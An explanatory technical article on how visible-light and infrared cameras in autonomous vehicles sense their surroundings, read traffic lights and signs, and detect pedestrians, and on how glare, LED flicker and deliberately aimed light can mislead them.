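# Visible-light and infrared cameras in autonomous vehicles: what each detects and how outside light can mislead it

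## What visible-light and infrared cameras measure

An autonomous vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates without a driver for some or all of a journey. To do that, it must constantly track its surroundings using cameras, radar (which sends out radio waves and times the echoes) and often lidar (which does the same with laser light). Li, Moreau and Ibanez-Guzman explain in *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) that cameras are better than radar and lidar at recognising what an object is, but worse at locating it.

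Most of these are visible-light cameras, which record in colour roughly the light people see. They work poorly in the dark, in fog and when they face a strong light, so some makers add an infrared camera. Didi's R2 robotaxi, for instance, carries a thermal camera among some thirty sensors, according to Gasgoo's *Didi & Raytron Advance Thermal Imaging for Next-Gen Robotaxis in 2026* (2026), an article that the camera's maker supplied.

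Visible-light and infrared cameras each measure how much radiation within a particular range of wavelengths reaches each point of the sensor during a short interval. Software identifies pedestrians and stop signs from those measurements. A pixel's reading does not indicate where the light came from. Sunlight reflected off a coat and light from a lamp someone has pointed at the lens both add to the same reading, as long as both are within the sensor's wavelength range.

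### Reflected light and emitted heat

Visible light and infrared are the same kind of radiation at different wavelengths, which engineers measure in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Four wavelength bands matter for driving.

| Band | Wavelength in micrometres | What the camera records | Usual sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.4 to 0.7 | Reflected light, and lamps directly | Silicon |
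| Near-infrared (NIR) | 0.7 to 1 | Reflected light, and lamps directly | Silicon |
| Short-wave infrared (SWIR) | 1 to 2.5 | Reflected light, and lamps directly | Indium gallium arsenide |
| Thermal, or long-wave infrared (LWIR) | 8 to 14 | Heat radiation from the objects themselves | Microbolometer |

The borders between bands are conventions, so anyone comparing papers has to check which one each uses. *Hyperspectral Sensors and Autonomous Driving* (Shah, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws the three shorter bands as in the table, while Li, Moreau and Ibanez-Guzman extend NIR to 1.4 micrometres and SWIR to 3 micrometres. A border near 1 micrometre is practical because silicon sensors stop detecting light at about that wavelength.

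In the visible, NIR and SWIR bands, a camera mostly records light that objects reflect from another source. Traffic lights and brake lights are exceptions because they emit their own. By day, the reflected light comes from the sun. About 43% of the solar energy that reaches the ground is visible, and about 52% is infrared. At night, the light comes mostly from street lamps and headlamps. Dipped headlamps reach only about 60 metres. Their light spreads out on the way to an object and again on the way back, so the amount that returns falls with the fourth power of distance, and an object twice as far away returns a sixteenth as much.

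A thermal camera works differently. All matter above absolute zero emits radiation over a continuous range of wavelengths, and Planck's law gives the strength at each wavelength for an ideal emitter:

B(λ, T) = (2hc² / λ⁵) × 1 / (e^(hc/λkT) − 1)

Here λ is the wavelength, T the temperature in kelvins, h Planck's constant, c the speed of light and k Boltzmann's constant. Plotted against wavelength, the curve climbs steeply to a peak and then falls away slowly. Setting its slope to zero gives the position of the peak, which turns out to depend on temperature alone:

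peak wavelength in micrometres = 2,898 / T

Wien's law gives the wavelength at which a warm object's emission peaks, in micrometres, as 2,898 divided by its temperature in kelvin. The sun's surface, at about 5,800 K, peaks near 0.5 micrometres, in the visible band. Skin and clothing at about 305 K (32 °C) peak at 9.5 micrometres, well inside the thermal band, and emit practically no light that an eye or a colour camera could detect. Li and colleagues give 12 micrometres for the human body, which is roughly where the peak falls if one counts photons (the packets in which light arrives) instead of adding up their energy. Ordinary thermal cameras respond to energy, so 9.5 is the more useful figure.

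The road, trees and parked cars also emit infrared radiation, so a pedestrian stands out in a thermal image only by emitting a different amount. Total emission rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a surface at 32 °C emits about 35% more than a similar one at 10 °C, but less than 3% more than one at 30 °C. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), who collected 4,000 pairs of colour and thermal images around Grenoble at air temperatures from 3.7 to 30 °C, warn in *Descriptor* that contrast falls as the surroundings approach body temperature.

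Material matters as well. Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *VisionSIM*, a simulator of robot sensors, compute the radiation leaving a surface as

emissivity × own emission + (1 − emissivity) × radiation arriving from elsewhere

where emissivity is a number from 0 to 1. A matt coat has a high value and shows its own temperature. Polished metal has a low one and acts as a mirror for heat, so it often looks cold whatever its temperature. The division between reflected light and emitted heat is therefore a little less clean than the table suggests.

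### The silicon sensor and its filters

In a visible-light camera, a lens focuses the scene onto a silicon chip with a grid of millions of photodiodes, one for each pixel. A photon with enough energy frees an electron in the silicon, and the chip measures the charge that builds up. A photon's energy in electronvolts is about 1.24 divided by its wavelength in micrometres. Silicon needs about 1.12 electronvolts, so it can detect wavelengths up to about 1.1 micrometres, well beyond the red end of human vision.

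Detecting longer wavelengths requires a different material. Shah and colleagues report that standard indium gallium arsenide responds from 0.9 to 1.7 micrometres, and that more expensive variants extend to about 2.6. Many short-wave infrared (SWIR) cameras therefore cover only part of the SWIR band. They remain rare on cars because the material is expensive, though sensors made from quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals) could be cheaper.

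A photodiode measures the amount of light but cannot distinguish its colour. Manufacturers therefore lay a mosaic of colour filters over the chip, most often in the Bayer pattern, where each block of four pixels has one red filter, one blue and two green. Each pixel measures one colour and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, so two-thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are estimates. Some automotive sensors have certain pixels without colour filters, to gather more light at night or to improve the recognition of traffic lights.

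The colour filters also let some near-infrared through. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without further protection, a silicon camera records this invisible light as red, purple or magenta, depending on the sensor. Designers usually prevent this with an infrared-cut filter, a layer in front of the sensor that blocks near-infrared and passes visible light. The filter keeps colours accurate in sunlight and blocks light from infrared lamps, but makes the camera somewhat less sensitive after dark. Removing it, or replacing it with a filter that passes only near-infrared, turns a colour camera into an NIR camera.

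Some sensors record both visible and infrared light. Sony Semiconductor Solutions has one for monitoring drivers and passengers, with a circuit that subtracts the infrared share from the colour pixels' signal. The sensor converts at least 35% of incoming photons with a wavelength of 0.94 micrometres into electrons.

NIR cameras often have their own lamp. Engineers call such systems active, and call cameras that rely on radiation from the scene passive. An infrared lamp can light the road further ahead than dipped headlamps are allowed to, because it does not dazzle anyone. Early systems used light at 0.85 micrometres, where silicon is more sensitive but people can see a dull red glow in the dark. Newer systems tend to use 0.94 micrometres, where the light is invisible and sunlight is less than half as strong, so it interferes less with the lamp's light.

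A range-gated camera sends out a short pulse of light and opens its sensor only when the reflection from a chosen distance is due, about two-thirds of a microsecond later for an object 100 metres away. Light scattered back by nearby fog arrives before the sensor opens, so it isn't recorded. The sensor records light from an oncoming headlamp only during that brief opening.

### Exposure time, dynamic range and readout

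Exposure time is how long the sensor collects light for one image. Jungerman and colleagues describe the result for each pixel with a formula that, in words, comes to this:

pixel value = processing of (the smaller of the charge collected and the pixel's capacity, plus noise)

Once a pixel is full, it is saturated, and a source ten times brighter than the limit gives the same value as one twice as bright. No later processing can recover the difference from that pixel. A shorter exposure avoids saturation but leaves dark areas lost in noise, while a longer one blurs moving objects. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 30 centimetres in a hundredth of a second. Cameras continually adjust the exposure based on the images they have just taken, so a bright light in one part of the scene can darken the rest of the image.

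Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the faintest light that a sensor can record at once. Makers give it in decibels, with 20 decibels for each factor of ten. Sony Semiconductor Solutions (2025) announced an 8.34-megapixel automotive sensor with a dynamic range of up to 150 decibels, or about 30 million to one. The maximum falls to 120 decibels, or one million to one, when the sensor is correcting for flickering LED lamps. It falls because LED lamps often pulse faster than people notice, and a very short exposure can capture bright light but may fall in the dark part of a pulse.

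Designers reach such ranges by putting several light-sensitive elements of different sensitivity into one pixel, or by merging exposures of different lengths. Manufacturers' figures depend on the measurement method, and a common standard is recent. In March, IEEE (2025) published a standard for automotive image quality that covers dynamic range, flicker and flare, which is stray light that bounces around inside a lens.

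A camera also takes time to read out an image. According to *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), driving cameras typically use a rolling shutter, which records the image row by row. Every row has the same exposure time, but each starts slightly later than the one above, as a timing diagram in *RnGCam* (2025) shows. In a laboratory camera from *Moment-Reenacting* (2026), the delay is 20 microseconds per row. At that rate, row 500 starts 10 milliseconds after the top row. A car crossing the view at 15 metres per second moves 15 centimetres in that time, so its upright edges look slanted. A light that flashes on and off within that time brightens some rows and leaves others dark.

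A global shutter prevents both effects by exposing all rows together. The *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) describes choosing one because a rolling shutter skewed upright lane markings whenever the small vehicle turned. Rolling shutters remain common largely because they cost less, and *Boxi* (2025), a study of sensor choices for robots, also describes this trade-off.

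### The thermal camera

A photon at 9.5 micrometres carries about 0.13 electronvolts, far too little to free an electron in silicon. Detectors that count such photons directly need deep cooling and are too expensive for cars. Automotive thermal cameras instead use a microbolometer, a grid of tiny thermometers. Each pixel is a thin membrane held above the chip to reduce heat loss. Incoming radiation warms the membrane, which changes the electrical resistance of a layer of vanadium oxide or amorphous silicon. The resistance changes by only about 1 to 3% per kelvin, according to *Silicon avalanche transition edge bolometer* (2026), and the membrane warms by far less than a kelvin. Even so, current sensors register differences of 0.05 °C in the scene. Software then corrects for differences between pixels and increases the contrast.

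A membrane takes time to warm and cool. Jungerman and colleagues put its time constant, the time it takes to complete 63% of any temperature change, at 5 to 15 milliseconds. Reaching 90% takes 2.3 times as long, up to about 35 milliseconds, which is longer than the 33 milliseconds between images at 30 images per second. Fast-moving warm objects therefore leave a faint trail.

Thermal images also have low resolution. Arbez and colleagues mounted a thermal camera of 640 × 480 pixels beside a colour camera of 1,448 × 1,086, which has five times as many. The vehicle in *Towards All-Day Perception for Off-Road Driving* (2026) paired a 640 × 512 thermal camera with a 1,920 × 1,080 colour camera. The Tura, a thermal camera that Teledyne FLIR OEM (2026) launched for cars in January 2026, also has 640 × 512 pixels, about a twenty-fifth as many as Sony's new colour sensor. Part of the reason is that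 a lens cannot focus radiation to a spot much smaller than the radiation's wavelength. At a wavelength of 10 micrometres, even an excellent wide-aperture lens produces a spot about 24 micrometres across. Thermal pixels are typically 12 micrometres wide, compared with 2.1 micrometres in the Sony sensor.

How much this matters depends on the task. Jobert, Delubac and colleagues (2024), in *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking*, reckon that a neural network needs a pedestrian to be only about 20 pixels tall. The distance at which that happens follows from the geometry of the lens:

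distance = (height of person × focal length) / (pixels needed × pixel width)

With a 13.6-millimetre lens and 12-micrometre pixels, a person 1.8 metres tall spans 20 pixels in a thermal image at 102 metres. Most of the researchers who made this calculation work for Lynred, which makes thermal sensors, but the arithmetic is easy to check. More pixels may not make the lettering on a sign readable, because paint and background at the same temperature may emit almost equally.

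Ordinary glass is opaque to a thermal camera. The bonds between silicon and oxygen in glass vibrate at frequencies that match wavelengths of about 9 to 10 micrometres, so glass absorbs the radiation that people emit most strongly. A thermal camera behind a windscreen would record mainly the windscreen's own heat, so it must be mounted outside the car or behind a special insert in the glass. Its lens must also be made of another material, such as germanium.

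### From image to braking

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of security research on vehicle cameras, describes the steps from scene to driving software. An image signal processor takes the sensor's output, fills in the missing colours, reduces noise, adjusts tones and often shrinks or compresses the picture. An object detector, which is a neural network, then draws a box around each object it finds and gives it a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. A box counts only if its score reaches a set threshold. Jobert and colleagues, for example, accept a pedestrian at 80% confidence. A lower threshold would detect more people but also cause more false alarms.

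Next, a tracker links boxes from successive images into objects with a position and a speed. It predicts where each object should appear next and looks for a matching box there. Designers commonly make it wait for several detections before it accepts a new object, and let it keep tracking a known object through a few misses. This filters out momentary errors but delays the acceptance of new objects. At 30 images per second, waiting for three images takes a tenth of a second, in which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels almost 3 metres.

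The planner then uses the tracked objects, usually after sensor fusion has combined them with radar or lidar data, to choose a path and speed. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a narrower function that brakes when it predicts a collision. Some newer systems replace much of this chain with a single network that turns images into a driving path, so they may have no separate detector whose mistakes one could count.

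### Scores for detectors and for attacks

Researchers usually grade a detector by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. A detector's box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, reaches a set minimum. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold step by step raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve is the average precision for one class of object, and the mAP is the mean over all classes. A widely used version also averages over several overlap minimums.

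Mehra, Riffard and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions*, used that version to compare visible and SWIR images of the same 800 road scenes in sun, cloud, rain and snow. Their best detector, retrained separately for each camera, gave these results:

| Class | Objects in the test | Visible | SWIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 828 | 0.352 | 0.218 |
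| Car | 5,092 | 0.569 | 0.470 |
| Truck | 897 | 0.568 | 0.488 |
| Bus | 566 | 0.495 | 0.478 |
| Bicycle | 217 | 0.344 | 0.251 |
| Motorcycle | 228 | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Mean (mAP) | 7,828 | 0.437 | 0.365 |

Mean average precision (mAP) weighs each class equally, so 217 bicycles count as much as 5,092 cars. It can also rise while the score for the most important class falls. Retraining on the visible images raised the mAP from 0.412 to 0.437, but the score for people fell from 0.397 to 0.352, so a safety engineer might well prefer the detector with the lower mAP. Scores from different test sets are not comparable, because harder scenes lower all of them.

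Deliberate interference is usually measured by its attack success rate, the share of trials in which it produced the intended error. The rate means little without knowing what counted as a trial and which error was intended. Kühr and colleagues tested near-infrared light against 12 image classifiers at distances of up to 20 metres, and their intended error was a wrong label for a traffic sign. A wrong label in an image may not cause a wrong manoeuvre. Suppose that interference spoils 15 of the 30 images taken in one second, a rate of 50%. If the bad images alternate with good ones, a tracker may bridge the gaps, but if all 15 come in a row, the object disappears for half a second. A fair test also reports how often the classifier fails without interference.

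### Accidental and deliberate interference

A low sun and a strong lamp deliberately aimed at the lens saturate pixels in the same way, and some remedies work against both. In bench tests by Kühr and colleagues, high-dynamic-range imaging, which engineers developed for difficult natural light, also reduced the effect of blinding attacks. They also reviewed 42 papers on camera security and 35 on robustness to ordinary disturbances, and found that the two groups of researchers had worked largely independently.

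Deliberate attacks differ from accidental interference because an attacker can choose the conditions. A maker can estimate how often sun glare causes a missed detection by driving enough roads in enough weather. But an attacker can test patterns on similar software beforehand and use the one that works best, so a good average over ordinary roads offers little reassurance against attacks. A high success rate in an experiment also doesn't measure how often such attacks will happen. Security engineers therefore rate an attack by how feasible it is and how much harm it could do, which is the approach of ISO 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. Emergency beacons and the infrared lamps of other cars are man-made, but they count as accidental interference because nobody chose their light to deceive a detector.

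## Reading traffic lights and signs

Traffic lights signal by colour, and road signs by some mixture of shape, colour and print. Road authorities choose all of these for human eyes, so a car needs at least one visible-light camera to read them. An infrared camera can help to find the light or sign, but it captures only part of the message.

To read a traffic light, software has to find the housing, then work out which lamp is on, its colour, whether it shows a disc or an arrow, and which lane it governs. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) used four public collections of street images, whose labels range from 4 to 20 classes of signal. The most detailed collection averages seven signals per image, so software also has to pick out the relevant one. The signals are small, averaging 16 × 51 pixels in that collection, or about 17 pixels of height for each of three lamps.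 In another collection they average 11 × 23 pixels, or fewer than 8 pixels of height per lamp.

The 2018 survey *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* describes colour and shape as perhaps the two features that best separate a sign from its background, and notes that they also define its meaning. Early sign-reading software looked for pixels of the right colour, whereas neural networks learn colour and shape together from examples. Shape alone can identify some signs, such as the octagonal stop sign. But in much of Europe, a black "50" inside a red ring is a maximum speed, and a white "50" on a blue disc is a minimum. Without colour, software has to tell them apart by whether the digits are darker or lighter than their background.

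The table shows how well each of the four bands meets these needs. Few tests have been done outside the visible band, so many of the infrared entries are inferred from physics.

| What the car needs | Visible | NIR | SWIR | Thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of signal or sign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Which lamp is on | Yes | Filament lamps only | Filament lamps only | Unreliable |
| Colour of lamp | Yes | No | No | No |
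| Colour of sign | Yes | No | No | No |
| Text and symbols on sign | Yes | Often | Often | Rarely |

### Colour and print in reflected light

A visible-light camera determines colour by comparing pixels behind different filters. A red signal produces a high reading behind the red filter and a very low one behind the green filter, and a green signal does the reverse. In one of the partly unfiltered patterns that Li and colleagues list, one pixel in each block of four has a red filter and the other three are clear. A red lamp registers strongly in both kinds of pixel, while a green one registers almost only in the clear pixels. This pattern can't separate green from blue, though, which matters for signs.

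Saturation can also remove a signal's colour from the image. At night a camera lengthens its exposure to record the dark street, and a lit signal may then saturate the red, green and blue pixels alike. The centre of the lamp then appears white, and its true colour shows only in a thin ring around it.

Software may misread a light's colour even when the colour is in the image. Pavlitska and colleagues labelled 388 outdoor images of a portable construction-site signal and tested six detectors on some of them, without any interference. All six had been trained on the same public dataset. The best had an average precision of 0.997 for red and 0.996 for green, while the worst had 0.973 for green but only 0.232 for red. The camera cannot explain that gap because the detectors were tested on the same images.

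A near-infrared (NIR) or short-wave infrared (SWIR) camera that blocks visible light cannot detect the colour of a traffic signal. The LEDs in modern signals emit in a narrow range, near 0.63 micrometres for red and 0.5 for green, and almost nothing beyond 0.7, so the camera will record an LED signal as dark whichever lamp is on. Old signals use filament bulbs, which emit mostly infrared, and their coloured lenses usually let much of it through. The lit lamp in these signals would appear bright, and software could infer its colour from its position.

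Li and colleagues report that NIR and SWIR images keep details such as lane markings and sign text, which thermal images lose. Black ink made with carbon absorbs infrared as well as visible light, so black digits on white stay legible. But many red and blue pigments absorb little near-infrared, so a red sign with white letters can look blank and pale. Leaves are much brighter in NIR than in visible light, so a white sign in front of trees may stand out less.

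Published scores say little about how much this matters. Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues (2023), in *IDD-AW*, collected 5,000 pairs of visible and NIR images on Indian roads in rain, fog, snow and low light. A prism in their camera split the incoming light, so both images showed the same scene at the same moment. They then trained a network to assign every pixel to one of 30 classes, and scored the overlap between its answer and the correct one, averaged over the classes:

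| Input | Rain | Fog | Low light | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 62% | 64% | 62% | 53% | 64% |
| NIR | 61% | 58% | 57% | 51% | 61% |
| Both | 66% | 65% | 63% | 53% | 67% |

Adding NIR to colour improved segmentation, but NIR alone did worse than colour. These scores are averages over 30 classes, which can hide a large loss on signs, and assigning pixels to a sign is much easier than reading it. For SWIR, the comparison by Mehra and colleagues covers only vehicles and people. There appears to be no published recognition rate for traffic lights or sign text in SWIR driving images.

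### What a thermal camera loses

A thermal camera may not be able to read black digits on a white metal sign. The metal conducts heat well, so the digits and background settle at nearly the same temperature, and most paints and plastics have an emissivity of around 0.9. Even a modest difference in emissivity may not show, because if the surroundings are as warm as the sign, the paint that emits less reflects exactly enough extra infrared to make up for it. Strong sun can make the digits faintly visible by warming them more than the white paint, but that contrast fades after sunset, when a thermal camera is most useful.

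Image processing cannot reliably restore a sign's print in a thermal image. In *Universal computational thermal imaging overcoming the ghosting effect*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that each reading combines temperature, emissivity and reflections from the surroundings, and that infinitely many combinations of the three produce the same reading. They separated the three by measuring many narrow bands between about 7.9 and 11.5 micrometres, and recovered facial expressions in complete darkness. However, they used a spectrometer at its shortest focusing distance, so the result does not show that the method could read a sign from a moving car.

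Low resolution also limits thermal cameras. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (Ni, Kühnel and Jiang, 2025), which describes a thermal detector built for pedestrian crossings, lists it as an obstacle along with the lack of colour and fine texture. With the 13.6-millimetre lens and 12-micrometre pixels from the pedestrian calculation above, digits 20 centimetres tall span only 4.5 pixels at 50 metres, so they would be hard to read even with perfect contrast.

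A traffic light produces some heat, and the lit lamp may be slightly warmer than the other two. But each lamp's cover takes time to warm and cool, so the warmest lamp may be the one that has just gone out. The heat pattern distinguishes red from green only by the lamp's position.

Researchers have measured whether software can at least find signals and signs in thermal images. Zhang, White and colleagues (2025), in *MS-YOLO*, trained a small detector on thermal street images from the camera maker Teledyne FLIR. These are four of its nine classes:

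| Class | Objects in the test | Precision | Recall | Average precision, lenient | Average precision, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 7,128 | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.814 | 0.570 |
| Person | 4,309 | 0.803 | 0.586 | 0.714 | 0.386 |
| Traffic light | 2,002 | 0.703 | 0.345 | 0.432 | 0.189 |
| Street sign | 2,472 | 0.703 | 0.352 | 0.438 | 0.255 |

Under the lenient score, a box is correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. The strict score averages results over that threshold and tighter ones. The detector missed about two-thirds of the signals and signs. It was designed for low-power devices, so a larger one would probably find more. Zhang and colleagues call the last class "stop sign", but the label in Teledyne FLIR's list is "Street Sign", which covers all types. The list also has no labels for lamp states, so even a detector with a perfect score would only locate each signal,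 without reporting whether it was red.

Detectors do much worse without thermal training labels. In *Thermal-Det*, Ranasinghe, Schenck and colleagues (2026) transferred knowledge from a colour-image detector to a thermal one and tested it on another selection of Teledyne FLIR's images. It scored 0.366 for people but 0.006 for traffic lights. They attribute the low score to the lights' small size and weak thermal contrast, and say that similar trends persist with full training. That is probably only part of the explanation, because their detector also scored 0.006 for motorcycles, while Zhang and colleagues' small detector, trained on thermal labels, reached 0.297 for motorcycles by the strict measure. The two tests are not identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that training matters as well as the sensor.

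The labels can complicate such tests. *InfraParis* (Franchi, Hariat and colleagues, 2024) used annotators to mark 7,301 street scenes in the colour images and software to transfer the outlines to the matching thermal images. This is efficient, but a sign may then be labelled in a thermal image where nobody could have found it. The dataset also follows the common scheme of putting all traffic lights in one class and all signs in another. There appears to be no published score for identifying lamp colour or reading the wording of signs from thermal images alone.

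One proposed remedy, *UTA-Sign* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), pairs a thermal camera with an event camera, whose pixels each respond only when the light reaching them changes. As the car moves, the edges of letters produce such changes even on dark roads. Software estimates the motion from the thermal images, aligns the edges and draws them into the thermal picture. In one of two example scenes, a sign detector identified both signs in the combined picture, while the best rival methods identified one. Two scenes are too few to establish an accuracy figure. The lettering comes entirely from the event camera, which records reflected visible light that the thermal camera cannot detect.

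### Signs in the headlamps

Most road signs have a retroreflective surface, which sends light back towards its source. Tiny glass beads or prisms in the sheet turn each ray around, whereas a matt surface scatters light in all directions. A common grade of white sheeting returns about 250 candelas per square metre for each lux that falls on it, while an ideal matt white board returns about 0.32. The sign is therefore nearly 800 times as bright as the board, which is why dipped headlamps reveal signs from much farther away than they reveal dark clothing.

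The sheeting on a sign returns headlamp light in a narrow cone around the headlamp, and the camera has to be inside that cone to detect it. Seen from a sign 100 metres away, a camera 0.7 metres above the headlamps is 0.4 degrees from them. At 30 metres the angle grows to 1.3 degrees, and the sheeting returns a much smaller share of the light towards the camera. However, the headlamps light a nearby sign more strongly, which partly makes up for the loss.

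A sign can also return too much light. If the camera has set a long exposure for a dark road, the sign's white letters and coloured background may both saturate and merge into one bright patch. A wide dynamic range, or an extra short exposure, keeps them distinct. Retroreflection does not help a thermal camera, but it gives an NIR camera with its own lamp a strong return, because the beads and prisms also work on infrared. Infrared from another source can produce unwanted reflections on the same sign.

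### Why an LED signal can look dark

A short exposure can miss the pulses of an LED lamp, as noted above. If it is shorter than the gap between two pulses and starts at a random moment, the chance of this is

chance of a dark lamp = (gap − exposure time) / length of one cycle

Suppose a traffic signal pulses 100 times a second and is lit for 2 milliseconds of each 10-millisecond cycle, leaving a gap of 8 milliseconds. On a sunny day the camera might use a 1-millisecond exposure. The chance that the whole exposure falls within the gap, making the signal look unlit, is then (8 − 1) / 10, or 70%. An exposure longer than 8 milliseconds always catches some light, and one of exactly 10 milliseconds catches the same amount whenever it starts. Many signals have shorter gaps or none, which lowers the risk.

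A single dark image would do little harm, but a camera can record many in a row. A camera that takes 25 images a second waits 40 milliseconds between them, which is exactly four cycles of this signal. It therefore samples the same point in the cycle each time, and the lamp may appear dark in every image until the camera's timing shifts relative to the signal's. A rolling shutter doesn't help much. At 20 microseconds per row, the camera reads a signal 51 pixels tall in only about a millisecond, so it can read the whole signal while the lamp is off.

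Lengthening the exposure from 1 to 10 milliseconds would let in ten times as much light and saturate much of the image on a sunlit street. Automotive sensors avoid this in two main ways. Some add a less sensitive light-collecting element to each pixel, which can stay open for a whole cycle without filling up. Others divide the exposure into short slices spread across the cycle. These methods reduce dynamic range, as in Sony's sensor, and increase blur on nearby objects.

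Software can combine several images before determining a signal's state, which Pavlitska and colleagues describe as a way to avoid flickering errors. But if it waits too long, it will be late to detect a real change from green to red. It must also recognise signals that flash on purpose, about once a second, because a flashing yellow light means something different from a steady one.

### Maps of signal positions

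Many automated vehicles carry a detailed map showing the position of each traffic light and the lanes it governs. Software uses this map and the car's position and heading to calculate where a signal should appear in the image. Pavlitska and colleagues explain that Apollo, an open-source driving system, searches for signals only in those regions, then uses a second network to determine each signal's colour. Their own system, ATLAS, runs detectors on two streams of camera images, one from a medium lens and one alternating between a wide and a telephoto lens. It then combines the detections with earlier images and the map to decide which signal applies to the car.

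Matching detected traffic lights to a map requires an accurate estimate of the car's position and heading. At 100 metres, a heading error of one degree shifts a signal's expected position by 1.7 metres. An error of two degrees shifts it by 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane, which could be enough to select the signal for the neighbouring lane. ATLAS therefore allows some mismatch between the map and the detected box. A wider tolerance accommodates larger position errors but makes it harder to separate signals that hang side by side.

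If the camera finds no signal where the map shows one, the software can also treat the signal's state as unknown and slow down, instead of assuming the junction has no signals. This is useful when an LED lamp looks dark to the camera or the sun is behind the signal. A detection where the map shows no signal may be false, but the software can't dismiss it for that reason alone, because roadworks bring portable signals and temporary signs that stored maps don't contain.

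The car's map cannot show which colour a traffic light is displaying, so it cannot correct the error when outside light changes the signal's apparent colour. Some junctions broadcast the state of their signals by radio, which gives the car a second source. At other junctions, the car depends on its visible-light camera for the signal's colour, even if it also stores the signs it has passed.

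## Detecting pedestrians by day and at night

Pedestrians have no standard colours or shapes, but they give off heat, so a thermal camera that can't read a sign may still detect a person. This matters most at night, when 77.7% of US pedestrian deaths in 2022 occurred, according to Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report*.

By day the visible-light camera has the advantage because it shows distant pedestrians in more detail. Jobert and colleagues fitted a colour camera and a thermal camera to a demonstration windscreen. The colour camera had 3.45-micrometre pixels behind a 5-millimetre lens, so a person 1.8 metres tall would span 20 pixels at 130 metres. The thermal camera, with a much narrower view, reached 20 pixels at 102 metres. Jobert and colleagues write that present automatic emergency braking (AEB) systems, which combine a visible-light camera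 with radar, cope with most situations above about 500 lux, roughly the light in a well-lit office.

### How headlamp light falls with distance

As noted above, headlamp light spreads out on the way to a pedestrian and again on the way back. Each loss grows with the square of the distance, and the two multiply:

light collected from the pedestrian = constant × lamp intensity × reflectance of clothing / distance⁴

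When the distance to a pedestrian doubles, the light returning to the camera falls to a sixteenth and the pedestrian's image covers a quarter as many pixels. Each of those pixels therefore receives a quarter as much light, and the object detector has to recognise a figure that is both smaller and darker.

Doubling the intensity of the headlamps extends the detection range by only 19% if the detector needs a fixed total amount of light from the person, or by 41% if it needs a fixed brightness in each pixel. Clothing can matter more. By the same reasoning, a coat that reflects 50% of the light should be detectable 1.8 to 3.2 times as far away as one that reflects 5%. Real dipped headlamps also aim most of their light below the horizontal, so a distant person's chest and head receive less than the formula predicts. A near-infrared camera with its own lamp is subject to the same fourth-power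 law, though it can use a stronger beam.

### Thermal range and stopping distance

A thermal camera needs no lamp, and its range depends mainly on resolution. The radiation that reaches the lens from a person falls with the square of distance, but so does the number of pixels the person covers, so the signal in each pixel stays about the same until the lens blurs the figure into its surroundings. Absorption by clear air makes little difference over a hundred metres. By the lens formula given earlier, a 1.8-metre person spans the required 20 pixels at 102 metres with a focal length of 13.6 millimetres and a pixel pitch (the spacing between neighbouring pixels) of 12 micrometres.

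A longer lens extends the range but narrows the view. Jobert and colleagues calculate that a 640 × 480 sensor reaches 69 metres with a 50-degree view and 102 metres with a 32-degree view. At 10 metres, the narrower view extends less than 3 metres to each side of the camera, so it would miss someone about to step off the kerb 4 metres to the right. They therefore recommend a narrow thermal camera for distant people and a wide colour camera for near ones.

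Whether 102 metres is enough depends on how long the car takes to stop:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Jobert and colleagues assume that the system takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 0.5 g, or half the acceleration of gravity. Good tyres on a dry road can manage about 0.9 g. With a 1-second reaction in both cases, the distances are:

| Speed | Braking at 0.5 g | Braking at 0.9 g |
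|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 24 m | 18 m |
| 60 km/h | 45 m | 32 m |
| 110 km/h | 126 m | 83 m |

At 60 km/h, the 60-metre reach of dipped headlamps is enough if the software recognises a pedestrian as soon as the light reaches them. At 110 km/h it is far too short, and a car that detects someone at 60 metres and brakes at 0.9 g still hits them at about 73 km/h. If the car detects the person at 102 metres, the same braking stops it in time, but braking at 0.5 g would leave it hitting them at about 55 km/h. The case for the longer range of thermal cameras is therefore strongest on fast, unlit roads.

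### Field trials of thermal range

The 20-pixel rule is an estimate, and Lynred tested it with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Staff of both wrote the study, Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024), in *On the Assessment of Thermal Cameras and Their Safety Implications*. The trials, as Jobert and colleagues describe them, used four targets: a woman 1.65 metres tall, a man of 1.75 metres, a cyclist, and a man of 1.7 metres with a German shepherd. The researchers recorded each at various distances, in town and in the country, by day (above 400 lux), at dusk and at night (below 5 lux). They compared two thermal cameras with the same pixel pitch and similar fields of view:

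| Resolution | Lens | Measured range | Range predicted by the 20-pixel rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 × 240 | 6.2 mm | 90 m | 44 m |
| 640 × 480 | 14 mm | 140 m | 99 m |

The predictions are for a person 1.7 metres tall. Both cameras did better than the rule, because the neural network reached 80% confidence when a person was about 10 pixels tall in the coarser image and about 15 in the finer one. The researchers found no significant difference in confidence between day, dusk and night. With a 1-second reaction time and braking at 0.5 g, a car travelling at about 91 km/h could stop within 90 metres, and one travelling at about 117 km/h could stop within 140 metres.

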